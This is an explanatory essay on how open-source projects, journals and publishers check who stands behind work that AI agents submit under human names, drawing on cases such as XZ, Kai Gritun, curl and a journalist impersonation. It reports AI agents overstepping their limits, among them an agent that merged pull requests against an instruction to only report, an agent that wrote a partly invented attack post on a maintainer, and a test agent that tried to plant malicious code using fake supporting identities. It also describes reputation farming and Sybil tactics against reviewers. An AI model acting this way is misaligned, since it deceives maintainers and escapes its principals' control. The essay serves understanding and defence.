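# Verifying who stands behind work submitted by AI agents under human identities

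## What does it mean for a person to stand behind a submission?

Open-source software projects, newspapers, freelance marketplaces and scientific journals accept work from people they have never met. For most of their history, they could assume that a person had made the work and that the name on it was, more or less, that person's name. But an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, can write an article, a paper or a piece of code and submit it under a human name. That name may belong to the person who runs the agent, someone who rented out their name, someone who has never heard of the submission, or nobody. Verification is how the receiving institution (the project, publisher, platform or conference that decides whether to accept the work) tries to find out which.

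In a made-up but ordinary case, a project that publishes a library for reading spreadsheet files receives a pull request, a proposed change to its code. The forty-line change fixes a bug in how the library reads dates and includes a test. The sender's account on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, has the name Marta Kowalczyk, a photograph of a woman in her thirties and a year of steady activity. The maintainer, who reviews and accepts changes, has never dealt with her before. What does the maintainer know about the sender?

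A GitHub account tells a maintainer very little about who stands behind a submission. Under terms in force since April 2026, GitHub requires a valid email address for a free personal account and treats a real name as optional. The terms also require a human to create every account, but users only promise this at sign-up, and a maintainer cannot check whether they kept the promise. A separate policy bans impersonation and fraudulent misrepresentation of identity, which gives GitHub grounds to act once somebody has exposed a fake. The photograph is whatever the account holder uploaded. The author's name on each change is even weaker evidence, since Git, the program that records changes, lets users set it themselves, according to GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*. A year of activity may also reveal little about the person's involvement. Neil (2026), in *Please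 stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes how easily a person can have a model pick out interesting projects, find faults in them and send fixes, without using or caring about any of them.

### Five claims in one phrase

"Marta Kowalczyk stands behind this change" can mean at least five things:

- *Existence*: the person presented as the sender is a real human being.
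- *Identification*: the institution knows which human being that is.
- *Authority*: the submission came from that person, or from someone or something acting with their permission.
- *Acceptance*: that person has read the work and takes responsibility for it.
- *Reach*: the institution can contact that person afterwards and impose some consequence.

People tend to run these together because for a colleague down the corridor they all hold at once. Among strangers they come apart.

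A programmer who works under a handle such as "nightjar7" is a real person whose identity the maintainer doesn't know. This is legitimate on GitHub and differs from an invented identity, where somebody supplies a name and history for a person who does not exist. A submission can also identify a real person who never authorized it. Anyone can type a famous programmer's name into Git's author field, and the maintainer will know who that programmer is but be wrong about where the change came from.

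Authority without acceptance is harder to spot. The best-documented example comes from *Who Approved This?*, in which Manji (2026) audited his own team at Bashi AI, a London startup where he was technical lead and let coding agents work through his GitHub account. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main version of the product needed approval from someone other than its author. Of the 263 changes merged by mid-October (excluding automatic bot updates), 71 rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. The agents had his authority, because he had set up the arrangement. He had made the decision behind some of the approvals and left others to the agents, but neither he nor GitHub kept a record of which were which. Manji does not claim that all 71 lacked a human decision, only that nobody can establish who decided each one.

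A person can sincerely accept responsibility for a submission and still be hard to hold to account later. Suppose a student reads every line of her code change and signs it with her real name, intending to answer for it. Two years later the project discovers that the code came from a product whose licence forbids copying. Her university address no longer works, she never signed a contract, and the most the project can do is block an account she has stopped using.

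The claims also do not build on one another. A project can ban "nightjar7" without learning the account holder's name, and the ban will hurt the holder if the account took years to build. GitHub also makes account holders responsible for everything that happens under their accounts. This may help with reach, but it does not establish acceptance, because the holder may never have looked at the work.

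Many maintainers now ask for acceptance directly. Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, requires a human in the loop who can demonstrate understanding of any new code, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Saucer (2026), in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, explains why from the reviewer's side. He works on the data-processing project Apache DataFusion. On one day he had three pull requests for the same problem, all raw agent output, and had to spend his time working out whether any human had checked them. He points out that he could have given the problem to an agent himself. If that is right, a person's own reading and judgement may be all that such a contributor can add.

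### Seven cases

The table applies the five claims to common cases. It assumes that names and contact details are genuine unless the case involves false ones. Each claim is about the person named or, if an agent is named, its principal, which is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

| Case | Existence | Identification | Authority | Acceptance | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person using AI as a tool | holds | holds | holds | fails if unread | holds |
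| Declared agent, known principal | holds | holds | holds | fails if unread | holds |
| Undeclared agent on its principal's own account | holds | holds | holds | fails if unread | holds |
| Invented identity | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Stolen identity (real name or documents, no consent) | holds | holds | fails | fails | fails: hits the victim |
| Rented identity (real name or account, lent with consent) | holds | holds | in form only | fails | partly fails: hits only the lender |
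| Agent acting outside what its principal asked | holds | holds | fails | fails | holds |

The top three rows are identical because whether AI wrote the work does not settle any of the five claims. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal library involve AI to some degree. He says the fixes used to be plain wrong but are now mostly in the right area. If he banned AI, he would lose most of his contributors.

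Those rows differ in how much the institution can see. On GitHub, a declared agent can use a machine account, which a human sets up for automated tasks and answers for. An agent using its principal's own account looks exactly like the principal, so the maintainer has no particular reason to ask who read the work. Running agents this way is common within organisations. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities. The rest run them on shared access keys or credentials inherited from human staff.

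Checking documents does not catch stolen or rented identities, because the documents are real. Telephoning the named person may not expose a rented identity either, since that person agreed to the use of their name and can truthfully confirm it.

In the last row, the problem arises after every identity check has succeeded. At Bashi AI, a research agent merged two pull requests despite an explicit instruction to report and take no action. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do. Real cases can also fall under more than one row. An agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on the matplotlib maintainer who had rejected its code. According to The Shamblog, somebody later came forward as the agent's operator and claimed neither to have ordered the post nor to have read it. That person remained anonymous, so identification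 and reach failed as well.

### Effort as a former filter

Institutions could once skip most of these checks because the work itself was evidence that the submitter had read and understood it. Somebody who wrote a forty-line fix by hand had to read it, and had to understand the surrounding code first. In *Vouch*, the documentation for a tool that keeps lists of trusted contributors, mitchellh writes that this effort "naturally filtered out" many poor contributions from unqualified people, and that his projects needed little else for more than twenty years. He argues that AI tools removed this filter by letting people produce plausible work with almost no understanding.

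The effort needed to produce work also limited how much was submitted. A maintainer with ten hours a week can give twenty pull requests half an hour each, but sixty only ten minutes each. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) makes the same argument for journals: if researchers produce *k* times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewing capacity stays fixed, each gets roughly 1/*k* as much checking. Effort limited deception too. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) observe that reliance on human labour had limited the scale and quality of online attacks.

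*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular software projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop", meaning low-value generated work. It found 1,786. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July, and the senders had disclosed their use of AI in 14% of cases. Only 76 projects had any such pull requests, and two of them supplied about 42% of the total. Part of the rise may come from maintainers starting to use the label, and the count excludes slop that nobody labelled. The study counts 1,074 distinct authors, most with a single flagged pull request, but it distinguishes them by GitHub account, so it cannot show how many people there were.

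*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an analysis of one journal where submissions rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and much of the increase was in manuscripts that scored high for AI assistance. In hiring, Galdin and Silbert found that generative AI made a tailored job application a weaker sign of ability. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) discusses this finding alongside the problems of peer review.

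Reviewers now look more at how contributors respond to feedback than at their profiles. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 82.4% of respondents gave high weight to professional responses to feedback, while only 23.4% did so for an active GitHub profile. The most common way of handling a suspected drive-by pull request was to ask the contributor to demonstrate understanding before review (55.6%). The reasoning is that a person cannot easily discuss a change without understanding it, but that may not hold for long. De Icaza already meets contributors who paste his review comments into a chatbot and paste back its output. As models improve, a good answer reveals less about the person who sent it.

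### Signatures, credentials and Sybil attacks

Most proposed replacements for effort rely on the *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. On GitHub, a contributor creates a pair of keys, keeps the secret one and adds the public one to their account. For each change, software on the contributor's computer uses the secret key to compute a signature from the content. GitHub checks the signature with the public key and, if it is valid, marks the change "Verified". Altering even one character afterwards would make the check fail.

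So the "Verified" mark ties a piece of work to a key, and the key to an account, but it does not tie the account to a human being. Whoever invented Marta Kowalczyk can create keys for her in a minute, and an agent that can use its principal's key will produce valid signatures. Bots can sign too, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, and a change keeps its mark even if the owner later revokes the key. Signatures are good evidence that a stranger has not borrowed a name in Git's author field, but they are almost no evidence that the named person exists or has accepted responsibility for the work.

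A *credential* is a digitally signed statement about its holder that others can check. For example, a university might state that the holder is on its staff, or a government that the holder is over eighteen. The signature shows that the issuer made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The statement's reliability still depends on how carefully the issuer checked the facts, and the easier a credential is to lend, sell or steal, the less certain it is that the person presenting it is the rightful holder.

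In what computer-security researchers call a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many by creating multiple identities. In the spreadsheet project, one operator might submit a harmful change as Marta Kowalczyk and then praise it from three other accounts, so that four people seem to agree. In July 2026, an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute tried much the same without any instruction to deceive, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The attack undermines any rule that depends on counting people. It also undermines bans, because a banned party can return under another name. GitHub's terms allow each person one free personal account and one free machine account, but that limit is hard to enforce using an email address.

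### Three measures

No check settles all five claims, and every check costs somebody something. Three quantities make the remedies comparable.

The *institution's cost per submission* is the money and staff time it spends on checking, divided by the number of submissions it receives, good and bad. A five-minute check takes less than two hours a week for twenty submissions, but more than eighty for a thousand.

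The *deceiver's cost per false identity accepted* is, on average, *a*/*p*, where *a* is the cost of each attempt and *p* is its probability of success. At $2 an attempt and a one-in-ten chance of success, that is $20. If the deceiver then uses the identity for fifty submissions before anyone catches it, each submission has cost 40 cents. A check can raise the cost per submission by being harder to pass, making attempts more expensive, or exposing false identities sooner.

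The *share of honest people turned away* includes people a check wrongly rejects and those who give up or never try because they lack the right document, contacts or money, or have good reason to hide their names. Institutions usually undercount it because they have no record of people who never submit. Losing these people can easily outweigh the benefit of the check. If 95 of every 100 senders are honest and a check turns away a tenth of those 95, the institution loses nine or ten honest contributors to stop at most five dishonest ones.

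## What happened when AI agents sent code to open-source projects?

The best-documented case of a false contributor predates AI agents. Many versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a free set of programs for compressing files. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained it for years when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change in October 2021. Jia Tan sent more, and in February 2022 Collin added one to the project's code for the first time. By the end of that year Jia Tan could add changes without anyone's approval. In February 2024 Jia Tan used that access to add a backdoor, hidden code that would have let an attacker run commands on many Linux computers without logging in. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces these steps through the project's emails and code history. Andres Freund, a developer, found the backdoor and disclosed it on 29 March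 2024, after it had reached pre-release versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux systems.

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, who did not respond when The Intercept (2024) asked for comment. Collin knew this contributor only by an email address, a GitHub account and the work. The work showed real understanding, so the effort of contributing, which used to filter out careless strangers, did not stop Jia Tan. Somebody had certainly read the malicious code, but acceptance also means answering for it, and nobody was going to do that. Identification and reach had failed from the start, but this hadn't mattered while the changes were good.

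Jia Tan also had help. Between April and June 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens wrote to the project's mailing list to complain about delays and urge Collin to hand the project over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. The pressure continued, and at the end of June he wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. Many of the email addresses involved have never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in stolen data. The *Timeline* concludes that the identities were probably fake, created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. If so, this was a Sybil attack on Collin's judgement. In March 2024, more people using unknown names urged Debian to adopt the version with the backdoor.

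All of this was slow. It took 14 months to gain the right to merge and another 14 to use it, for one project.

### Kai Gritun

An AI agent can build up a history of accepted work much faster than Jia Tan, who waited 14 weeks between a first patch and a first merge. A GitHub account named Kai Gritun was created on 1 February 2026. Within two weeks it had sent 103 pull requests to 95 repositories (where projects store their code), as Gooding found in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, a report for the security company Socket. Maintainers merged several of them, including changes to Nx, a tool for building large software projects, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, which checks JavaScript code for faults.

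Kai Gritun was an AI agent, but its GitHub profile did not disclose this, so maintainers deciding whether to merge its code saw only a human-sounding name. The agent did disclose it when advertising its services by email. Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who also maintains the PouchDB database, received an email in which the sender introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent". According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the email also cited more than six merged pull requests and offered help with important projects.

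The account was a few days old and sent 103 pull requests to 95 repositories, so nearly every project received just one. A single small fix would not have looked strange. The account's activity elsewhere was more revealing, since seven pull requests a day to unrelated projects is a lot for anyone. But a maintainer who checked that activity would also have seen that other projects had accepted the account's work.

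The profile seemed to show a person who did not exist. Some person or organisation presumably ran the agent, but the profile hid the agent's involvement, so maintainers could not identify who ran it or reach anyone beyond the account. They also had no evidence that a human had read any of the changes.

Socket described the activity as "reputation farming", or collecting accepted work to look trustworthy. It warned that someone could later use such an account for a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker harms many users at once by tampering with a component that other software depends on. Open-source projects ask strangers for small useful fixes, and a contributor who has had a few accepted is still far from being allowed to merge code.

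If each of 95 projects independently had a 1% chance of eventually giving such an account the right to merge, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99⁹⁵, or about 62%. Assuming independence favors the operator, because one public exposure can ruin an account's reputation everywhere at once, as Socket's report may have done here. An operator could respond by spreading the work across many names, so that no single profile would show the unusual pace.

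### The matplotlib case

The agent MJ Rathbun was much easier to spot. In February 2026 its account, crabby-rathbun, sent matplotlib a minor speed improvement for a task labelled "Good first issue", which marks easy work for newcomers. Willison (2026) noted in *12th February 2026* that the submission was clearly AI-generated and that the profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji associated with OpenClaw, free software for running autonomous agents. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the pull request under the project's human-in-the-loop rule.

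The rule worked as a check on code. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. To write it, the agent had looked through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. Shambaugh says on his site, The Shamblog, that some of the post's details were invented. He spent hours that day writing a public reply.

Nobody has publicly identified the operator who later came forward. Shambaugh had asked whoever ran the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove control of the account without revealing a name. The operator published an explanation on the agent's blog, which is similar evidence of control. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but withheld them to avoid starting a witch hunt.

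The Shamblog reproduces a statement in which the operator says the agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did. The operator told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". If this is true, the operator had authorized the pull request in a general way, but acceptance failed by design because the operator had told the agent to stop asking.

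It is less certain whether anyone authorized the attack. Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent wrote and published it without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved it at 20%, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5%. His best evidence is the activity record on The Shamblog. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. It also published long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them by hand. But the operator is anonymous, could have invented the whole explanation, and was able to message the agent throughout that time. The record is good evidence that a machine did the work, but it doesn't rule out a short instruction from a person at the start.

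Shambaugh could not hold anyone to account, whichever of his three explanations was correct. The account's name did not help identify the operator either. A reader traced its profile photograph to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He could make this request only because the operator had chosen to make contact six days after the attack.

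He contrasts this with Ars Technica's coverage of the story, in which the news site published quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site admitted the error and its reporter apologised. More than 1,300 comments followed from readers who knew who was responsible. Knowing the publisher's name did not prevent the false quotations, but it meant that somebody had to correct them.

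### The AI Security Institute's test

MJ Rathbun's operator wanted it to send code to open-source projects, but in July 2026 agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took actions that nobody had asked for. The institute had set seven AI models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks and run it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

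No person had authorised that submission. The people named on it did not exist, and the institute, which was the agent's principal, had asked only for a solution to the challenge. Identity checks usually rest on the assumption that there is a person behind the submission who is hiding, lying or careless. In this case, the principal was a reputable institution that did not know what its agent was doing.

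The party responsible for the agents could be reached in the end, but not because of anything the maintainer did. The institute's own security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. Without that disclosure, the maintainer would have had only some suspicious accounts to go on.

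For these tests, AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that error. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

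The 19 actions were also not independent. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. The figure of 10 runs out of 122 should not be read as a rate for agents in general. Even so, one agent invented supporters for its own submission, unprompted, within four days, whereas in the XZ case strangers had pressed Collin for months.

The institute also says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful. A member of the public who suspected some of the code was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. The maintainer who refused the pull request had the time and attention to review it properly.

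### Curl and the cost of reading everything

The maintainers of curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over networks, have had less and less time. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. For years the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, faults that an attacker could exploit. In 2024 about 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share was below 5%, by Stenberg's estimate in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. A bounty pays for correct reports without penalizing wrong ones, so once a model could write a plausible report in minutes, it made sense to send in a lot of guesses.

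Each wrong guess took far more of the maintainers' time than the sender's. Axios quotes an estimate from Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation that a report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. At that rate, a hundred reports would take one person between five and twenty working weeks. Curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. It also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub. It soon decided that the move was a mistake and returned to HackerOne, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026), but it did not bring back the payments.

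The quality of the reports then recovered, even though almost all now involved AI. In April, Stenberg wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the share of reports that identified confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%. By October, hundreds of reports had arrived within a few months, all involving some use of AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says these reports are typically accurate but much too long, and that invented reports had almost disappeared since spring.

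Ending the payments probably removed some of the guesswork. But when Stenberg informally polled other maintainers, people from more than twenty projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. A change at so many projects at once suggests that better models and tools mattered more than anything curl did.

The reports improved, but handling them did not take less work. Stenberg estimated in spring that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, or about 200 in 2026 for every 100 in the same length of time in 2025. Of these, the number that described real vulnerabilities rose from fewer than 5 to about 30, and each of those needs a patch, an investigation of when the fault appeared and a public advisory. The number that did not describe a vulnerability also rose, from about 95 to about 170. Many of these were useful, since around 43% of all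 reports in 2026 described an ordinary bug, but somebody had to read them all to find out which.

In May, *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) described Stenberg spending almost all his days on security reports and his wife worrying about his hours. In October, about ten reports a day arrived over a weekend and the following days. The curl project then decided that, from 26 October, people should report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public so that more volunteers could help. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a known fault and says he sees no way to avoid this.

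One delivery in November suggests that knowing who sent the reports would have helped very little. A curl maintainer had enrolled the project in a free scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, and on 5 November an automated email arrived listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The sender was known, invited and easy to contact. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five of the 45, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The confirmed share was lower than the 2026 average for reports in general.

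Maintainers can often judge a vulnerability report without trusting its sender, because many reports now include code they can run to trigger the fault. Accepting a pull request requires more trust, because the project will ship the code and maintain it for years, and a passing test does not rule out something harmful elsewhere in the change.

Curl is now also receiving more pull requests. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 describes a steep rise over about a month in changes made at least partly with AI. Many senders pasted in long generated explanations, and he suspects that some of them did not understand what their agents had produced. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. This is gentler than a vouching list such as Vouch, because newcomers can still submit. But like any rule that counts people,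 it is open to a Sybil attack, because an operator with five accounts could have ten pull requests open.

The same rise has brought curl more contributors. By 21 November 2026, the project had merged code from over 200 people that year, more than in any previous year, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of that date. Fourteen people had had ten or more changes merged that year, and five of them were newcomers. In the 5 December edition, Stenberg says that many new contributors are clearly using AI for the help and confidence they need. He now spends more time reviewing their work, and a person still approves every change.

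## Why do checks on freelancers miss false identities?

Curl's maintainers can often run code to see whether a reported fault is real, but an editor buying an article can't observe the interviews and reading behind it. Editors have therefore usually relied on the writer's name and published articles, or "clips", as evidence that somebody competent did that work. In 2026 an impostor used the name and clips of a working journalist to sell a story to Science, a leading scientific journal with its own news section.

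### The Caroline Williams impersonation

Caroline Williams is an established freelance science journalist in the United Kingdom. On 19 June 2026, Science published a story under her name that she had not written, about how the heartbeat affects the brain's handling of information. Science took the story down 89 days later, on 16 September, and posted a statement saying that the author had been impersonating a science journalist, according to *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked* (Cutts, 2026).

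Science's managing news editor, John Travis, said his team had dealt with the writer only by email. So had the scientists interviewed for the story, as Tom Zeller Jr. reports in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026). An email program displays whatever name the sender typed in when setting up the account. Mail systems can check that a message came from the domain in its address, but anyone can open an account with a free mail service under a name close to Caroline Williams's. Her clips were real, easy to find, and showed that she was a good journalist, but nobody had established that she was writing the emails.

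An impostor can easily get past busy editors. Brookshire (2026), in *2-Factor Authorification*, points out that editors get hundreds of emails a day, that a familiar name comes as a relief, and that most writers have several email addresses. She says the impostor's first draft was sloppy and the editor reworked it until it was usable. An editor who trusts the name on a weak draft may blame its flaws on a bad day.

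The scientists might also have noticed something wrong. The impostor emailed people Williams had known for years to ask for quotes, and one of them found the tone of "her" email confusing, according to Williams's public posts, which Cutts collected. But a slightly odd email from an acquaintance gives someone little reason to call her editor.

Checking the facts would not have exposed the impostor, because the published story was accurate, according to Columbia Journalism Review. However, Cutts notes that two of its quotations came from other writers' articles. A recycled quotation can match the scientist's words exactly and still misrepresent the reporting, since the scientist never said them to this writer. To catch that, somebody has to ask the people quoted whether they gave the interview, which is a separate task from checking the science.

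People outside Science exposed the impostor. Over the summer, editors at several other science magazines received pitches from the impostor and separately warned Williams. One pitch, on the body's internal signals and mental illness, reached Nature on 24 August. It named no researchers and linked to none of the studies it mentioned. Two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams personally, still exchanged several rounds of emails with the sender before they became suspicious. Brendan Maher, Nature's features editor, then contacted the real Williams. She posted screenshots of the messages on LinkedIn with a warning to editors, and by mid-September someone at Science had seen the post.

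This worked because there was a real Caroline Williams, who could confirm that she had not sent the emails and had good reason to say so publicly. If the impostor had invented a name, no one could have complained of being impersonated. Luck also played a part, because Undark, the digital science magazine that Zeller runs, received a pitch from the false Williams too and turned it down only because the idea did not suit the magazine.

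### What nobody knows about the impostor

Science paid for the story, and nobody has publicly identified who took the money. Cutts suggests the payment might still help trace them, although Williams says the British police closed her case very quickly. According to *The age of impersonators and AI* (Looi, 2026), the impostor has maintained that the affair is a misunderstanding.

The evidence that AI was used is weaker than the evidence of impersonation. After publication, the pitch and first draft were analyzed with Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and the results suggested that the writer had relied heavily on AI. Cutts ran one of the impostor's public emails through the same program, which rated it 100% AI-generated, but she says there is no conclusive evidence. Even a perfect detector of AI text could not show whether a person pasted a chatbot's text into every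 email or an agent ran the whole correspondence. Nothing published so far shows that an agent ran it, though Looi lists a rogue AI among the explanations people have considered.

The motive is puzzling, because freelance science journalism pays badly. Cutts puts Science's rate at around $1 a word, with more for experienced writers. Suppose an 800-word story earns $800, an AI-written pitch takes five minutes to write and send, and one pitch in a hundred succeeds. Each sale would then take a little over eight hours of pitching. If drafts and emails took another eight, the impostor would earn about $50 an hour. These are modest earnings, but Brookshire observes that such fees buy much more in some countries than in others, and AI makes it possible to work under several names at once.

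Payment checks can miss a false identity when the contributor is new to the publication. Looi, an editor who commissions freelancers, says that even a real freelancer who changes bank accounts causes trouble for a publication's finance department, and he cannot see how an impostor gets the money. A new account is a warning sign if the publication has paid the writer before. But a first-time contributor has no earlier account to compare it with, so unless somebody matches the account holder's name to the byline, the finance department pays whoever sent the invoice.

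It is also unclear how common this is. In October 2026 Linda Geddes, another science journalist, published an investigation into someone who had been using her name. Looi thinks her findings suggest there may be only a few impostors, or even just one. Brookshire has heard similar stories from other writers and editors, and suspects that the practice extends well beyond science journalism. Both could be right, since one person with a chatbot can send many pitches.

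### Asking somebody other than the sender

About a year before the impersonation became public, Undark began requiring freelancers to tick a box on its submission page confirming that they had read and understood its AI policy, which bans AI-generated text in pitches as well as drafts. "It hasn't mattered," Zeller writes in Columbia Journalism Review. He says unwanted AI text now also comes from journalists and academics with recognisable names. Both the checkbox and GitHub's rule that a human must create each account rely only on people's promises to comply.

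A phone call worked better for Undark, which earlier in 2026 received an elaborate pitch about Project 100,000, a scheme under which the American military drafted men with low IQ scores during the Vietnam War. The editors could find no publishing record for the writer, so they asked for a video meeting. The writer refused and agreed to a voice call only after much insistence. The editors spoke to a young woman, possibly a child, who said she was in Pakistan and who did not know the material in her own pitch.

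The call revealed a lack of acceptance, since she could not answer for a proposal she had apparently never absorbed. It worked because she had to reply immediately and in her own words. By email, she could have pasted in a chatbot's answers, as some of de Icaza's contributors do. The call did not tell Undark who she was, however. She may have given her real name, and she had placed articles elsewhere.

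In an investigation for The Local, a Toronto magazine, the editor Nicholas Hune-Brown describes questioning a freelancer by email. The freelancer, who called herself Victoria, had sent him a pitch quoting people she said she had interviewed. The magazine contacted one of them, the doctor Danielle Martin, who had never heard of Victoria. Hune-Brown then asked Victoria whether the quotations came from her own interviews and requested some clips. She replied at length that the quotations were all original, and said she wrote a regular newsletter for another Canadian magazine, The Walrus. The link she supplied led to a newsletter without her byline, and The Walrus confirmed that she did not write it.

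Victoria's long, confident answer was useless as evidence, but two short replies from people she did not control settled the question. Checking with other people has an advantage over judging the prose because it does not get harder as AI models write better. Whether Martin gave the interview does not depend on how well the pitch is written. The check takes the editor some time per pitch, and it depends on busy strangers writing back.

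It also leaves open who the sender is. City AM's *Mass hallucinations* describes a London journalist's pursuit of a freelancer named Joseph Wales. The journalist at first suspected that Wales's odd pitch about an AI chicken shop was a hoax meant to embarrass him. Wales turned out to be a man in Nairobi. The follow-up, City AM's *From fake AI journalism to very real lives*, prints a summary of the investigation that its reporter had asked ChatGPT to write. The summary lists an English-sounding false name, stock photographs, made-up résumés and AI-generated pitches. There was no real Joseph Wales for an editor to warn, so exposing him took a journalist willing to investigate one pitch at length. Few editors could investigate every stranger who writes to them that way.

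Editors are now looking for a check that is more thorough than a tick-box but less than a full investigation. Looi heard at a conference that Science had started to insist on a video call with every journalist. His own team plans to confirm identities through a second channel besides email, such as LinkedIn, WhatsApp or Signal. This works if the editor finds the contact details independently, because an impostor will answer a telephone number given in the pitch. A message to the writer's long-standing LinkedIn account, for example, reaches the real person. Such a message would very probably have stopped the false Caroline Williams, since Maher exposed her in more or less the same way.

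Video calls let the editor see the caller's face, which helps if the editor knows what the writer looks like. Some people at the conference suggested asking callers to touch their faces, to disrupt any face-swapping software. Several others told Looi that the newest filters still work when callers do this.

Checking freelancers' identities takes much less time if editors first choose which pitches to commission. Suppose a magazine receives a hundred pitches a week and commissions three. Fifteen minutes on the phone with every sender would take 25 hours, but calling only the three whose ideas it wants would take 45 minutes. The later calls still protect the magazine's money and reputation, but they don't save editors the time spent reading the other 97 pitches.

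### What a marketplace checks

Freelance marketplaces and remote employers usually know more about who they are dealing with than an editor who receives work by email, because they can require documents before anyone starts work. Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, asks for a government-issued identity document and a selfie before it marks a freelancer's identity as verified. Suppose a freelancer who says he is Daniel Reyes, a programmer in Ohio, goes through checks like these.

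He starts by photographing his passport. Software examines the layout and security features and checks that the details are consistent. For example, the lines of characters at the bottom include digits calculated from the document number and dates, and a careless forger gets them wrong. If everything matches, the marketplace has good reason to think that the passport is genuine and that a Daniel Reyes exists, but it does not yet know whether he is the one holding it.

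The selfie is meant to show that the person presenting the passport is its owner. Software scores how closely the face in the selfie matches the passport photograph, and the company sets the minimum score it will accept. A higher minimum catches more impostors, but it also rejects more honest people whose photographs are old or badly lit. Many systems also require the person to turn their head or follow a prompt, so that a printed photograph won't pass. A pass shows that somebody who looked like Daniel Reyes was in front of a camera for about a minute.

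Location checks use the network address of a freelancer's computer, which roughly shows where it connects to the internet. An employer may also send a laptop to the freelancer's home. Both methods locate a machine, but the person operating it can be somewhere else.

Finally, the marketplace may pay only into a bank account in the name on the passport. This relies on the bank's identity check and creates a record that investigators can follow. But it establishes only who receives the money first, and Daniel Reyes can then pass it on to anyone.

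If he passes all these checks, the marketplace has far better evidence for existence and identification than Science had. But it has verified a person on one day, and the client then relies on an account for months. The next table shows how these checks, and the two that editors use, apply to the three kinds of false identity.

| Check | Invented identity | Stolen identity | Rented identity |
|---|---|---|---|
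| Identity document alone | Caught unless the forgery is good | Gets through | Gets through |
| Document and selfie | Caught unless both are good fakes | Caught unless somebody can fake the victim's face | Gets through |
| Location | Gets through with a local helper | Gets through with a local helper | Gets through if the lender hosts the machine |
| Bank account in the same name | Caught unless a bank accepted the false name | Caught unless somebody opened an account in the victim's name | Gets through |
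| Message to an independently found contact | Gets through if the invented person has a profile | Caught if the real person replies | Gets through |
| Live questions about the work | Caught if the caller does not know the work | Caught if the caller does not know the work | Caught if the lender takes the call and does not know the work |

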